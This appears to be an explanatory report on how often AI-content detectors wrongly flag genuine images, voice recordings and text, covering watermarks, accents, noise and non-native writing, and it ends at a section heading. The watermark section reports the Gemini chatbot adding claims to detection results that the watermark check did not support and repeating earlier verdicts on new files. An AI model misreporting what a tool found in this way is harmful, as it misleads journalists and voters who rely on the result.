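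A classifier responds to how a picture looks, so it can flag a genuine picture that looks strange. Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) explain in *What is AI 'watermarking' and does it work?* that Google's SynthID checker looks only for the SynthID watermark. Cameras do not add this watermark, so blur or bad light should in principle matter much less. Ali's clean result with the SynthID check fits that expectation.

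A watermark check keeps to its intended false positive rate only if the developer sets the threshold on enough photographs. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) reports tests of seven research watermarks other than SynthID. The researchers set each threshold on 100 unmarked images, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, then tested it on 500 others. Five watermarks exceeded that rate: Tree-Ring (1.7%), ZoDiac (2.0%), HSTR (2.7%), HSQR (2.8%) and PRC (3.4%). The other two, T2S and TAG, had rates of 1.0% and 0.8%.

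The small sample can explain much of the excess. With 100 scores, the 99th percentile lies just above the second-highest score. A new unmarked image has about a 2 in 101 chance of scoring higher than that, so the expected false positive rate is about 2% rather than the 1% target. T2S and TAG score every image against 100 keys, which yields far more scores for setting the threshold, and their false positive rates were close to the target. A company like Google can avoid this error by using many more photographs.

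Google introduced SynthID in 2023 and had marked more than 20 billion items with it by late 2025, when it added a SynthID check to its Gemini chatbot. On October 7, 2026, Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a public website for checking files. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, reports that the site covers marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. When Novak uploaded a fake picture from Grok, which is not on that list, the site found no mark and displayed a warning that a company outside the scheme might have generated it.

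In July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes used a SynthID watermark to expose a fake picture of US Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. But Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says a watermark can also mean that AI created or edited only part of an image.

### Why Google's checker contradicted photographers and politicians

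Google's checker has flagged pictures that seem to be genuine. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found in October that the tool had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. These five cases are not enough to calculate a false positive rate without knowing how many genuine pictures the tool passed.

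When a result like this is disputed, the watermark software may have detected a mark that isn't there, or the chatbot may have misreported what the software found. The mark may also be real, if someone edited the picture with Google's AI and forgot or never noticed.

Misreporting by the chatbot is the best documented of these. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write the reply, so the reply can include claims that the watermark doesn't support. Novak gave Gemini a fake picture, made with Google's own tools, of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified it as AI-made or AI-edited, but added that someone had inserted the mascot into a real photograph from March 2024, which Novak could not find.

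In *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk traced a series of errors to the Gemini chatbot. Schenk started four chats, one each with an AI-generated image, an AI-generated video, a real photo and a real video, and asked Gemini about a watermark. Schenk then uploaded a file of the opposite kind to each chat and asked again. Gemini repeated its first answer in all four chats, so a genuine photo uploaded after an AI-generated one was labeled AI-generated. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. Google told Lead Stories on July 16, 2026 that it had fixed the problem, and Schenk's retest supported this. Until then, a journalist who checked a batch of campaign photos in one chat could have received a false positive for every genuine picture after a single fake.

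The cause is less clear in The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026). In January, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong, who appeared calm during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong was crying. Gemini first reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the White House picture and in a cropped copy, but not in Noem's version. In a second check, it called the White House picture authentic and did not mention SynthID. In a third, it reported that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI.

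The second reply described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fits Noem's picture, so the chatbot had probably confused the two files. The fault Schenk found cannot explain the first reply, because that reply distinguished between the files. Google could not reproduce the first result. Either the first check reported a mark that wasn't there, or the third missed one that was. The White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored, so this is not a false positive, but checks on a genuine picture could have been just as inconsistent.

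In *Novel Vulnerability Report*, the photojournalist Georg Berg (2026) complains about Gemini's assessment of a photograph that had apparently never been processed by Google's AI. Berg says it began as a raw file from a Canon camera, and that he adjusted the exposure and sharpened selected areas in Adobe Lightroom without generative AI. Gemini flagged the picture as carrying a SynthID mark and as mostly or entirely edited or generated by Google's AI. The file also carried Content Credentials, a signed record of its editing history.

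Berg argues that textures such as beards and fabric, and the edges of the selected areas, caused an error in the watermark check. heise online's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026) states a similar explanation as fact. But the explanation seems to come from Berg's chat with Gemini, and a chatbot's account of another program's result is weak evidence. Google rejected the complaint after about a minute with the note "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", which doesn't settle the cause either. A better test would be to export the same raw file with and without the selective edits and check each version in a fresh chat. A mark that appeared only in the edited version would support Berg's explanation.

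A detector's correct result can also look like a mistake when people don't know that a photo was edited with AI. Since February 2025, Google Photos has added SynthID watermarks to real photos that users change with Reimagine, a generative editing feature, according to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025). Some changes, such as recoloring a small flower, may be too small to leave a detectable watermark. A politician who receives an edited photo from a volunteer may not know about the edit, and could honestly deny that AI was used even though the watermark is real.

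Google's change to its tool makes it less likely that forgotten edits explain the results for all five politicians' images. But the change does not by itself show that the watermark reader was wrong, because it could have been a stricter threshold, a fix to how the tool reports results, or only more careful wording. Someone who disputes a result should check the original camera file as well as the posted copy. If only the posted copy carries a mark, some step in between probably added it.

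### What the correct verdict would be

On April 29, 2026, the Scottish National Party (SNP) and its leader, First Minister John Swinney, posted a campaign picture from Edinburgh. It showed Swinney in front of supporters with signs, below a digital billboard about household bills. The writing on some signs was garbled, some faces were blurred and a few bodies seemed to merge. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* (2026) reports that at least two dozen social media users questioned the picture. News agency photos showed that the event was real, with readable signs and a noticeably darker billboard. The party said that it had edited the picture quickly because bright sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people were real. It did not say whether it had used AI.

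If it did use AI, a detector would be right to report AI editing, but a voter would be wrong to conclude from the flag that the event never happened. The edit was meant to be cosmetic, and the picture still shows Swinney and his supporters under that billboard. Its details are unreliable, however, so nobody should use it to identify a person in the crowd or read a sign. The most accurate verdict would be "real event, retouched, details unreliable", which a score between 0 and 1 cannot express. A platform could reasonably label the picture or ask the party for the original, but would have no good reason to remove it as a fabrication.

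A small edit can mislead more than a large one. In June 2026, before a parliamentary by-election in Makerfield, in northwest England, two versions of a picture of Reform UK campaigners circulated. In one, a man held a sign saying he would rather vote for the sex offender Jimmy Savile than for Labour. In the other, he held a banner with the Reform candidate's face. Reform MP Lee Anderson shared the second version as the original. Full Fact's *Row over 'Jimmy Savile' banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026) reports that the forensics expert Siwei Lyu concluded that AI had replaced the banner. Full Fact found no evidence that the first version had been altered, and a councillor in the picture later apologized for posing beside the sign.

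The SNP's AI edit damaged signs and faces across the crowd, while the one in Makerfield mainly changed a single banner, but only the Makerfield edit deceived people about what had happened. Similarly, in the 2026 local elections someone changed the apparent ethnicity of the supporters in a real photo Anderson had posted, according to Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online*. A detector that measures how much of a picture AI has altered cannot rank these edits by how misleading they are.

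NewsGuard's results show how much depends on the definition. The five tools together flagged 63% of the light edits and about 75% of the heavy ones, so they hardly separated a brighter sky from an invented missile strike. Counting their verdicts under two different rules changes which tool looks best:

| Detector | Correct verdicts if every AI edit should be flagged | Correct verdicts if only changes of meaning should be flagged |
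|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 42 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| ZeroGPT | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
| ScamAI | 35 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
| Hive | 28 or 30 of 45 | 35 or 37 of 45 |
| Sightengine | 24 of 45 | 31 of 45 |

Under the second rule, a program that never flagged anything would get 30 right. Only Hive clearly beat it.

Light AI edits should count if a label means only "AI tools touched this", but not if flagged photos are removed as fakes, because flagging a lightly edited photo then does the same damage as any other false positive. Ng argues that even a minor AI enhancement leaves traces, and a detector can't determine the editor's intentions. Cosmetic requests can also change factual details, as the SNP's garbled signs and AFP's four-fingered pilot suggest. But many people take a flag as proof that a photo is fake, and photographers have objected to such labels for years. Wccftech's *Photographers Are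 Upset, As Meta Messes Up Image Labeling* reports that in 2024 Meta marked photographers' own pictures as AI-made, including a basketball photo by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer.

Vendors would therefore need to publish separate rates for unedited and lightly edited photos. Suppose a campaign posts 100 photos of real events, 20 of them lightly edited with AI. At NewsGuard's rates, AI or Not would flag about 5 of the 80 unedited photos and 17 of the 20 edited ones. Hive would flag none of the 80 and about 5 of the 20. The rates for edited photos may be too high for ordinary phone touch-ups, because chatbots like those NewsGuard used typically redraw the whole picture even when asked only to change the lighting. Still, for this campaign, the platform's rule on light edits would matter more than either tool's false positive rate on unedited photos.

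## How often are genuine voice recordings flagged, and do accent and poor sound raise the rate?

Five voice detectors flagged between 8% and 15% of genuine speeches from the European Parliament. Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025), in *SCDF*, set each threshold knowing which recordings were genuine, so a platform that has to fix its threshold in advance should expect more errors. The rate can be much higher for some accents and for poor recordings, depending on the detector. Using AI to remove noise from a poor recording can raise the rate further, and one widely used detector flagged 82% of genuine recordings after this step.

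### What voice detectors respond to

Researchers developed many of these detectors to protect voice logins, such as a bank line that recognizes customers by their speech. The field took its terms from that work, calling genuine speech "bona fide" and anything an impostor plays to the system "spoofed". Researchers train many detectors on recordings released by ASVspoof, a series of public contests.

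Some detectors use a short list of measurements that engineers chose in advance, such as the energy in each frequency band. Others use a spectrogram, which shows how that energy changes over time. Many of the strongest pass the sound wave itself through a large network that has already learned the general patterns of speech from unlabeled recordings. A small classifier then learns from the network's output to separate genuine clips from synthetic ones.

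Detectors seem to rely heavily on traces of the vocoder, the part of many speech generators that produces the final sound wave. In *AUDDT* (2025), Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues ran a common detector, Wav2Vec2-AASIST, on 31 audio collections. Two of these contain genuine speech that researchers had passed through a vocoder without changing the words or the voice. The detector judged only 2% of the clips in one collection genuine and 10% in the other. Some developers train detectors on such speech, labeled as fake, because it improves detection of synthetic speech. Zhu and colleagues argue that this training also makes detectors flag genuine speech after harmless processing.

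A detector's accuracy also depends on which genuine recordings it was trained on. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) further trained a leading open-source detector, DF-Arena 1B, on English audiobook readings and synthetic copies of them. It then classified about 99% of clips from the same collection correctly. But when they ran it on genuine speech from the latest ASVspoof release, half of it with an AI-altered tone of voice, it flagged 99.9% of the genuine clips. After they added some of those recordings to the training data, it still flagged about 25%.

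### Why the equal error rate hides false positives

Most papers on voice detectors report an equal error rate instead of a false positive rate. The equal error rate is the share of genuine clips that a detector flags when its threshold is set so that it misses the same share of fakes. A perfect detector scores 0%, and guessing scores 50%. The European Parliament figures above are equal error rates.

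This is a convenient way to compare detectors, but researchers find the balancing threshold afresh for each collection, which a platform can't do.

Suppose the scores of genuine and fake clips follow two bell curves of the same width, and the equal error rate is 1.4%. If background noise raises every score by one standard deviation, the two groups stay equally far apart, so the equal error rate doesn't change. But if the threshold isn't moved, the detector flags about 12% of genuine clips, up from 1.4%.

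In practice, the share of genuine clips a detector flags can be far higher than its equal error rate. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested their audiobook-trained detector on speech that an AI program had restored, its equal error rate was 17%, but it flagged 88% of the genuine clips at its actual threshold.

### Five English accents

Accent, language and non-native status are separate. Accent is how someone pronounces a language, and native English speakers from Delhi, Sydney and Toronto have different accents. A non-native speaker learned the language after another one and may have a strong accent or almost none.

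*FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) was an early and broad test of the effect of accent. It drew on about 0.9 million genuine English clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. For each of five accents, it used 4,900 clips of women and 8,100 of men, all in their twenties.

The training set for all six detectors came from the ASVspoof 2019 contest and has 25,380 clips, only 2,580 of them genuine. Yadav and colleagues set each threshold at the equal error point on the contest's test set, where the detector flags genuine clips and misses fakes at the same rate, and did not change it afterward. For Wav2Vec2-AASIST, that threshold flagged 0.23% of the contest's genuine clips. The researchers also tried a stricter threshold for flagging, at which the detector missed 8% of the contest's fakes.

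| Share of genuine clips flagged | Canadian | US | British | Australian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST, women | 21.5% | 29.3% | 33.9% | 61.5% | 73.8% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST, men | 27.4% | 27.1% | 26.8% | 21.8% | 55.1% |
| Same detector, stricter threshold, women | 0.9% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| Same detector, stricter threshold, men | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 6.8% |
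| PS3DT, women | 42.6% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 79.5% | 67.8% |
| PS3DT, men | 71.8% | 75.1% | 83.3% | 81.8% | 77.9% |

The other four detectors flagged at least 80% of every group, and one of them, LFCC-GMMs, flagged every clip. Rates that high reveal little about the effect of accent, so the comparison depends mainly on Wav2Vec2-AASIST and the spectrogram-based PS3DT.

Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged genuine speech by South Asian women, the group with the most false positives, 52 percentage points more often than genuine speech by Canadian women. The stricter threshold reduced the gap to 27 points, but it protected nearly every other group better. South Asian women were then 30 times as likely as Canadian women to have a genuine clip flagged, up from about three times.

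The evidence that accent itself causes these gaps is weaker than their size suggests. Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged 61.5% of clips by Australian women but only 21.8% by Australian men, its lowest rate for any group of men. PS3DT did worst on Australian women and British men. Yadav and colleagues suggest that detectors do best on US speakers because most training recordings are American, but Canadian women and Australian men had lower rates. The result for South Asian speakers is the most consistent, since Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged them most often among both women and men.

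Microphones could explain part of the pattern, because volunteers record themselves on their own devices, which may differ from country to country. Yadav and colleagues also count clips, not speakers, so a few prolific volunteers may have recorded a large share of a group's clips. They repeated each measurement on five random samples and got almost the same rates for Wav2Vec2-AASIST each time. But all five samples came from the same pool of recordings, so this agreement doesn't show whether the rates would hold for other speakers or microphones.

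The study's finding on stuttering has a similar weakness. On average, the six detectors flagged 82% of 21,855 genuine podcast clips with stuttering, which Yadav and colleagues compare with an average error of 5.3% on the contest's clean, fluent speech. But at the same thresholds, the detectors also flagged an average of 77% of Common Voice clips by fluent US women in their twenties and 81% of those by fluent US men. So most of the increase seems to come from using recordings other than the contest's clean ones. Only Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged stuttering much more often than fluent speech (70% against 27% to 29%), and that gap may partly reflect other differences between podcasts and read sentences.

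### Does the training data explain the gaps?

Tests of gender give the best clue to the cause because their results conflict. In FairSSD, most detectors flagged men's genuine speech more often than women's. PS3DT, for example, flagged 81% of clips by US men in their thirties and 42% of clips by US women of the same age. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that two other detectors flagged women's genuine speech more often than men's, by 5.0 and 5.7 percentage points.

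Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *What You Train Is What You Get*, tested whether the training data could explain this. They trained 384 models on mixtures ranging from only women's voices to only men's voices, each model covering one type of fake. For 31 of the 32 types, the gender with fewer training recordings had the higher error rate. Accents that are rare in the training data may also have higher error rates, although the researchers varied only gender.

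Balanced training nearly eliminated the gap for detectors that used spectrograms, but most of it remained for those that used WavLM, a large network already trained on other speech. The gap may therefore begin in that earlier training, which detector developers seldom control.

Adjusting thresholds afterward also has limits. Fursule and colleagues tried six methods, and none changed the gap in equal error rates, because moving a threshold doesn't alter how well the scores separate genuine speech from fakes. Separate thresholds for women and men can still bring their false positive rates closer together. In the group's earlier work, this cut the gap by 54% to 75% when the training data was balanced. Doing the same for accents would require the platform to identify each speaker's accent and apply different thresholds to different voters.

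### Five languages in one parliament

SCDF uses fewer speakers and more uniform recordings. Staněk and colleagues took 1,250 genuine clips of 50 speakers from European Parliament events, ten for each of Czech, English, French, German and Spanish. They used four speech generators to produce 236,000 fakes from the same speakers' recordings. The five detectors all use the same large speech network but differ in their classifier or training data.

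| Equal error rate | All | Czech | German | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, 2019 training data | 7.6% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| MHFA, 2019 training data | 11.4% | 10.4% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% |
| AASIST, newer training data | 14.8% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 14.1% | 13.5% |
| MHFA, newer training data | 13.3% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
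| SLS, newer training data | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 12.8% | 12.6% |

The lowest overall figure is close to the false positive rate of about 7% that Chandra and colleagues' results imply for the best commercial audio detector. But they tested that detector on disputed recordings of all kinds, while the recordings here are official speeches.

The trouble several detectors appear to have with German seems to come from the fakes rather than the genuine clips. Staněk and colleagues ranked the clips by score and tested whether the scores in any language were higher than chance would explain. They found no significant difference between languages for the genuine clips with any of the five detectors, but they did find one for the fakes with all five. These detectors may therefore miss more fakes in some languages without flagging genuine speeches in those languages more often.

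The shared source makes the comparison fairer than one between volunteers with different phones, but ten speakers per language is a small sample. For a detector that flagged 10% of the 250 genuine clips in one language, the margin of error would be about ±4 percentage points if every clip were independent, and about ±19 points if all clips from one speaker got the same verdict. The true margin is somewhere in between, so the test could easily miss a gap of five or ten points between languages. It would probably detect a gap of 52 points, the difference between Canadian and South Asian women in FairSSD.

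The two studies are compatible, because one compares accents within English and the other compares languages. Neither measures non-native speech. Some of the people speaking English in the Parliament may have learned it as a second language, but SCDF does not label them. Staněk and colleagues mention that a label for native status could be added later. All of the speakers are experienced, so the results are weak evidence of how detectors would treat a nervous first-time candidate or a member of the public at a town meeting.

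Zhu and colleagues' results cover more languages but are harder to interpret. Wav2Vec2-AASIST got only 26% of its verdicts right on a Japanese collection, compared with about 80% on two multilingual collections made up mainly of English and other European languages. These figures don't show how often the detector flagged genuine Japanese speech, because they combine verdicts on genuine and fake clips. The detector got 96% right on a collection that Zhu and colleagues describe as accented English. But the paper that introduced the collection describes it as Latin American Spanish, so this result isn't evidence that the detector copes with accents in English.

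### Noise, phone lines and replay

Rally recordings contain crowd noise, and a secret recording made in a restaurant contains other people's conversations. Anacin, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Speech Enhancement on Audio Deepfake Detection*, added two such sounds, cafeteria noise and babble, to the 2019 ASVspoof test clips. They used AASIST, a detector trained only on clean speech, without retraining it.

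They measured noise as the ratio of speech power to noise power, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equal, at 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times the power. They also cleaned the noisy clips with two AI programs, SEGAN and MetricGAN+. Without noise, the equal error rate was 1.4%.

| Equal error rate | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB | 15 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
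| Cafeteria noise | 42.6% | 36.8% | 12.2% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Cafeteria noise, cleaned with SEGAN | 14.0% | 11.9% | 9.0% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| Cafeteria noise, cleaned with MetricGAN+ | 40.4% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| Babble | 32.4% | 28.4% | 20.1% | 8.8% | 3.0% |
| Babble, cleaned with SEGAN | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Babble, cleaned with MetricGAN+ | 42.8% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |

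Noise at a hundredth of the power of the speech doubled the equal error rate, and when the two had equal power (0 dB), the detector was not much better than guessing. The table does not show how many genuine clips a detector with a fixed threshold would flag. Noise could make it flag more genuine speech or miss more fakes, depending on whether the noise raises or lowers its scores. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) notes that echoing rooms, telephones and consumer microphones also distort speech, and that there are few systematic tests of how noise affects detectors.

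Detectors built on large speech networks hold up better. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2025) tested ten detectors on recordings degraded in 18 ways. On clean clips, nine of the ten had equal error rates below 1.3%. Most held up well against moderate noise and background music, but their performance dropped substantially at 5 dB. Wave2Vec2BERT performed strongly even then. All the clips came from a single collection, and the detectors had been trained on that type of recording, which made the task easier than judging an unfamiliar voice in an unfamiliar room.

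Changes in pitch or speed hurt detection more than noise did, even when the sound quality was still acceptable. That could affect genuine political clips, since people often speed up videos before sharing them. Filtering out low frequencies hurt detection more than filtering out high ones. This suggests that detectors depend more on low frequencies, although Li and colleagues interpret it as dependence on high ones. Phone lines cut off high frequencies, and that loss alone may do less harm than one might expect.

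Most of the detectors also performed worse on compressed audio. Li and colleagues tested MP3, Opus (the format WhatsApp uses for voice messages) and four neural codecs, which use AI to compress and rebuild speech. The neural codecs reduced performance the most. Like Anacin and colleagues, Li and colleagues report results at the equal error point, so their figures can't show how many more genuine voice messages a platform would flag.

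*SENTRY* (2026) reports that a new detector had an equal error rate of 5.05% on speech in a standard phone format, which keeps no sound above 4,000 hertz. The detector had trained on the same types of fake used in the test. Its equal error rate on another collection was 1.25%, but the collections also differ in other ways, so the phone format may explain only part of the gap.

Wav2Vec2-AASIST correctly classified more than 90% of ASVspoof clips that had passed through phone and internet call systems, according to Zhu and colleagues, who credit training that included artificial distortions. But a detector can be highly accurate on such collections and still flag many genuine recordings, because genuine clips can be a small share of the total. In the 2019 ASVspoof test set, for example, about 90% of the clips are synthetic.

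Replay means playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again, for example by filming a radio with a phone. Designers of voice logins treat a replayed recording as an attack, because an impostor could use one to get into an account. But a replayed recording of a real political speech is still genuine.

Zhu and colleagues included a collection that consists entirely of replayed genuine speech, and Wav2Vec2-AASIST's accuracy on it was 8.7%. The paper does not make clear whether replays counted as genuine, in which case the detector flagged about 91% of the clips, or as attacks, in which case it passed about 91% of them.

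Detectors may also wrongly flag rally speeches, in which candidates shout, laugh and lose their voices. Zhu and colleagues warn that detectors could mistake natural expressiveness for a sign of fakery, and only three of the 31 collections focus on emotional speech.

### AI noise removal

Many call apps remove background noise automatically, and journalists clean up recordings so that audiences can follow them. Zhu and colleagues used five AI programs to clean recordings from three datasets that researchers use to test detectors. One detector, Wav2Vec2-AASIST, flagged 82% of the cleaned genuine speech. Zhu and colleagues give no figure for the same recordings before cleaning, so the recordings themselves may account for some of the errors.

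Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues got a similar result when they ran their audiobook clips through Sidon, an AI program that restores speech. The words and the speaker stayed the same. The detector that had been about 99% accurate on the audiobook collection flagged 88% of the restored genuine clips. A simpler detector flagged only 21% of them, but it also flagged 94% of the genuine speech from the latest ASVspoof release.

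The detector behind the 88% figure had already been trained on genuine speech with an AI-altered tone of voice, so training on one kind of processing did not carry over to another. When the researchers added speech restored by Sidon to the training data, the detector flagged 12% of the restored genuine clips, though the rate varied widely between training runs. A developer might therefore have to retrain a detector whenever a popular app changes its noise removal.

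Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues trained a version of the detector to sort clips into four groups, according to whether the speaker was human or synthetic and whether AI had altered the tone of voice. It labeled the speaker synthetic in 5% of unaltered human clips (106 of 2,000) and 34% of altered human clips (683 of 2,000). Yet it misjudged whether a clip had been altered for only 2 of 8,000 clips.

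The detector was therefore far more reliable at detecting that software had altered a voice than at determining whether the voice was human. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues recommend reporting the two findings separately. For a cleaned recording of a candidate, "human speaker, processed sound" would be more useful than a single score, just as "real event, retouched" would be for the Scottish campaign photo.

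Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that cleaning degraded audio with AI before detection improved results. The studies are compatible because Li and colleagues cleaned genuine and fake clips alike and measured errors at the best threshold for the cleaned set, while Zhu and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, as a platform would.

The effect of cleaning a recording also depends on how noisy it is. In Anacin and colleagues' test, SEGAN cut the equal error rate from 42.6% to 14.0% in the loudest cafeteria noise but raised it from 2.8% to 5.9% in the quietest, so cleaning an already clear recording can make detection less accurate. MetricGAN+ generally produced better-sounding speech than SEGAN but helped the detector much less in loud noise, so a recording that sounds cleaner isn't necessarily easier to classify.

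Cleaning only part of a recording may do less harm. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues altered the tone of voice in 10% of the speech in genuine clips, the detector's estimate that a clip was fake rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Altering half of the speech raised it by about 9 points.

People can also use ordinary audio processing to cause false positives deliberately. In a test of only eight recordings, *Proteus* (2026) reports that such processing pushed a commercial detector toward a "fake" verdict on genuine speech far more easily than toward a "genuine" verdict on synthetic speech.

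### Judging a leaked recording

Suppose a guest at a private dinner secretly records a candidate with a South Asian accent and sends the file to a reporter through a messaging app, which compresses it. The reporter removes the clatter of plates with an AI tool, and a detector then flags the result. The accent, the noise, the compression and the cleaning could each have contributed to the flag.

None of these tests combines accent, poor sound and political speech. Their separate rates can't simply be added or multiplied, because they come from different detectors, thresholds and recordings. The reporter should at least test both the original file and the cleaned one. If the detector flags only the cleaned version, the cleaning is the likely cause.

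Listening closely is not a safe alternative to using a detector. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants recognized real recordings less reliably than they spotted most kinds of fake. The typical listener judged about two thirds of all recordings correctly. Pooled human judgments were far more accurate than pooled detectors on home videos, but a moderator can't assume that people have the same advantage with sound alone.

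A better check is to run the same detector on undisputed recordings of the same candidate, made on a similar phone in a similarly noisy room and sent through the same app. If the detector flags those too, a flag on the leaked recording is weak evidence that it is fake.

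## How often is text written by people flagged as AI-generated, and are non-native writers flagged more?

Commercial text detectors rarely flag human-written English passages a few hundred words long as AI-generated. In a 2026 test on application essays written before ChatGPT, two leading tools labeled fewer than 1 in 200 as AI-written. The share rose as high as 2.8% when "mixed" verdicts (part human, part AI) were also counted. Free detectors range from making almost no errors to flagging nearly everything.

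The most direct figures for political text come from the British and Swedish parliaments. A detector trained on parliamentary prose flagged one genuine text in each country when it judged whole texts, but 1% to 3.5% of genuine texts when one suspicious paragraph was enough to flag a text. Detectors from 2023 flagged non-native writers far more often than native ones. A 2026 test of current commercial tools found no such gap, but the tools made few errors to compare.

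### Perplexity and plain vocabulary

Many early text detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If p₁, p₂, … p_N are the probabilities it assigned to the N words the writer actually used, the perplexity is (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N). A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

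Suppose a language model gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The phrase's perplexity is 2.8. If the writer replaces the second and fourth words with rarer ones that each have a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 14.1. A perplexity detector flags text that scores below some threshold, so it is more likely to flag the first version.

Plain vocabulary lowers perplexity because language models assign higher probabilities to common words. Someone who learned English as an adult may write "important" in every paragraph where a native speaker would vary the word. Grammatical errors should raise perplexity, since a wrong preposition is less probable than the right one. Non-native writing can therefore look more or less machine-made, depending on which effect is stronger.

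### The 2023 study of non-native essays

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven popular detectors on 88 essays by US eighth graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones.

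All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays (19.78%), and at least one detector flagged 89 (97.80%). The second figure is the combined error rate of the seven detectors, though it is easily mistaken for the rate of a single one.

The overlap also shows that a second detector may be a poor check on the first. If the seven detectors had made independent mistakes, they would have unanimously flagged at most 3% of the essays, or about three. They unanimously flagged 18, and those essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

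To test whether vocabulary was the cause, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choice in the TOEFL essays sound more native. The average rate at which detectors flagged these essays fell from 61.22% to 11.77%. When they asked it to simplify the words in the American essays, the rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. The first result is the stronger evidence because the rate fell even though an AI had rewritten parts of the essays. In the second, some detectors may have responded to ChatGPT's involvement rather than to the simpler words.

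The two groups of essays also differed in age, task and topic, so the 56-point gap can't all be due to language background. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a later review of studies relevant to medical students, reports a similar gap. Across six experiments, detectors flagged a median of 55.7% of texts by non-native writers and 3.2% of those by native writers.

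Liang and colleagues warned that most of the detectors they tested ran on GPT-2 and that newer ones might behave differently. Commercial tools have since changed a lot, but many older methods are still free to download.

### Free detectors on non-native academic writing

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 free detectors on documents from Wordvice, an academic English editing company that employs one of the three researchers. Non-native speakers wrote the documents, mostly academic papers and application essays, and native speakers then edited them. The full collection has 135,389 pairs of original and edited versions. The rates below cover the 104,752 originals from 2018 to 2022, almost all from before ChatGPT's release.

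| Type of detector | Share of genuine originals flagged |
|---|---|
| Simple statistics on how predictable the words are | Log-rank, log-likelihood, entropy and GLTR: all above 99% |
| More elaborate comparisons of word probabilities | Binoculars 0.0–0.1%; DetectLLM-LRR 0.1–0.2%; DiVeye 0.4–2.1%; BiScope 0.6–1.9%; LastDE+ 19.5–19.9%; Fast-DetectGPT 24.7–25.2% |
| Classifiers trained on labeled examples | MAGE 16.7–21.9%; RADAR 75.8–88.3%; RoBERTa 92.7–93.1% |

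The ranges cover two sets of figures that the paper gives for the same years.

The rates above 99% mostly reflect the choice of threshold. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything at 0.5 or more. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.5 on the log-likelihood detector corresponds to a perplexity of about 148, while the average document's score corresponds to about 20. A detector set this way would flag almost any fluent prose, whoever wrote it. In another study, *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), GLTR flagged only 6.83% of untouched human texts.

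These rates can't show whether the detectors flag non-native writers more often, because there is no comparison group of native writers. The edited versions are more informative because the author and content stay the same while the English improves. If non-native phrasing were the main cause of false positives, editing should have reduced them consistently.

After editing, the share of genuine documents flagged fell by 9 to 13 percentage points with MAGE, but rose by 5 to 6 points with Fast-DetectGPT and about 7 points with LastDE+. Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes prose more predictable, which raises the scores of detectors that measure predictability. Correcting a candidate's English before publication could therefore make a flag more or less likely, depending on the tool. The amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in how much a detector's score changed.

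### Commercial detectors on genuine essays

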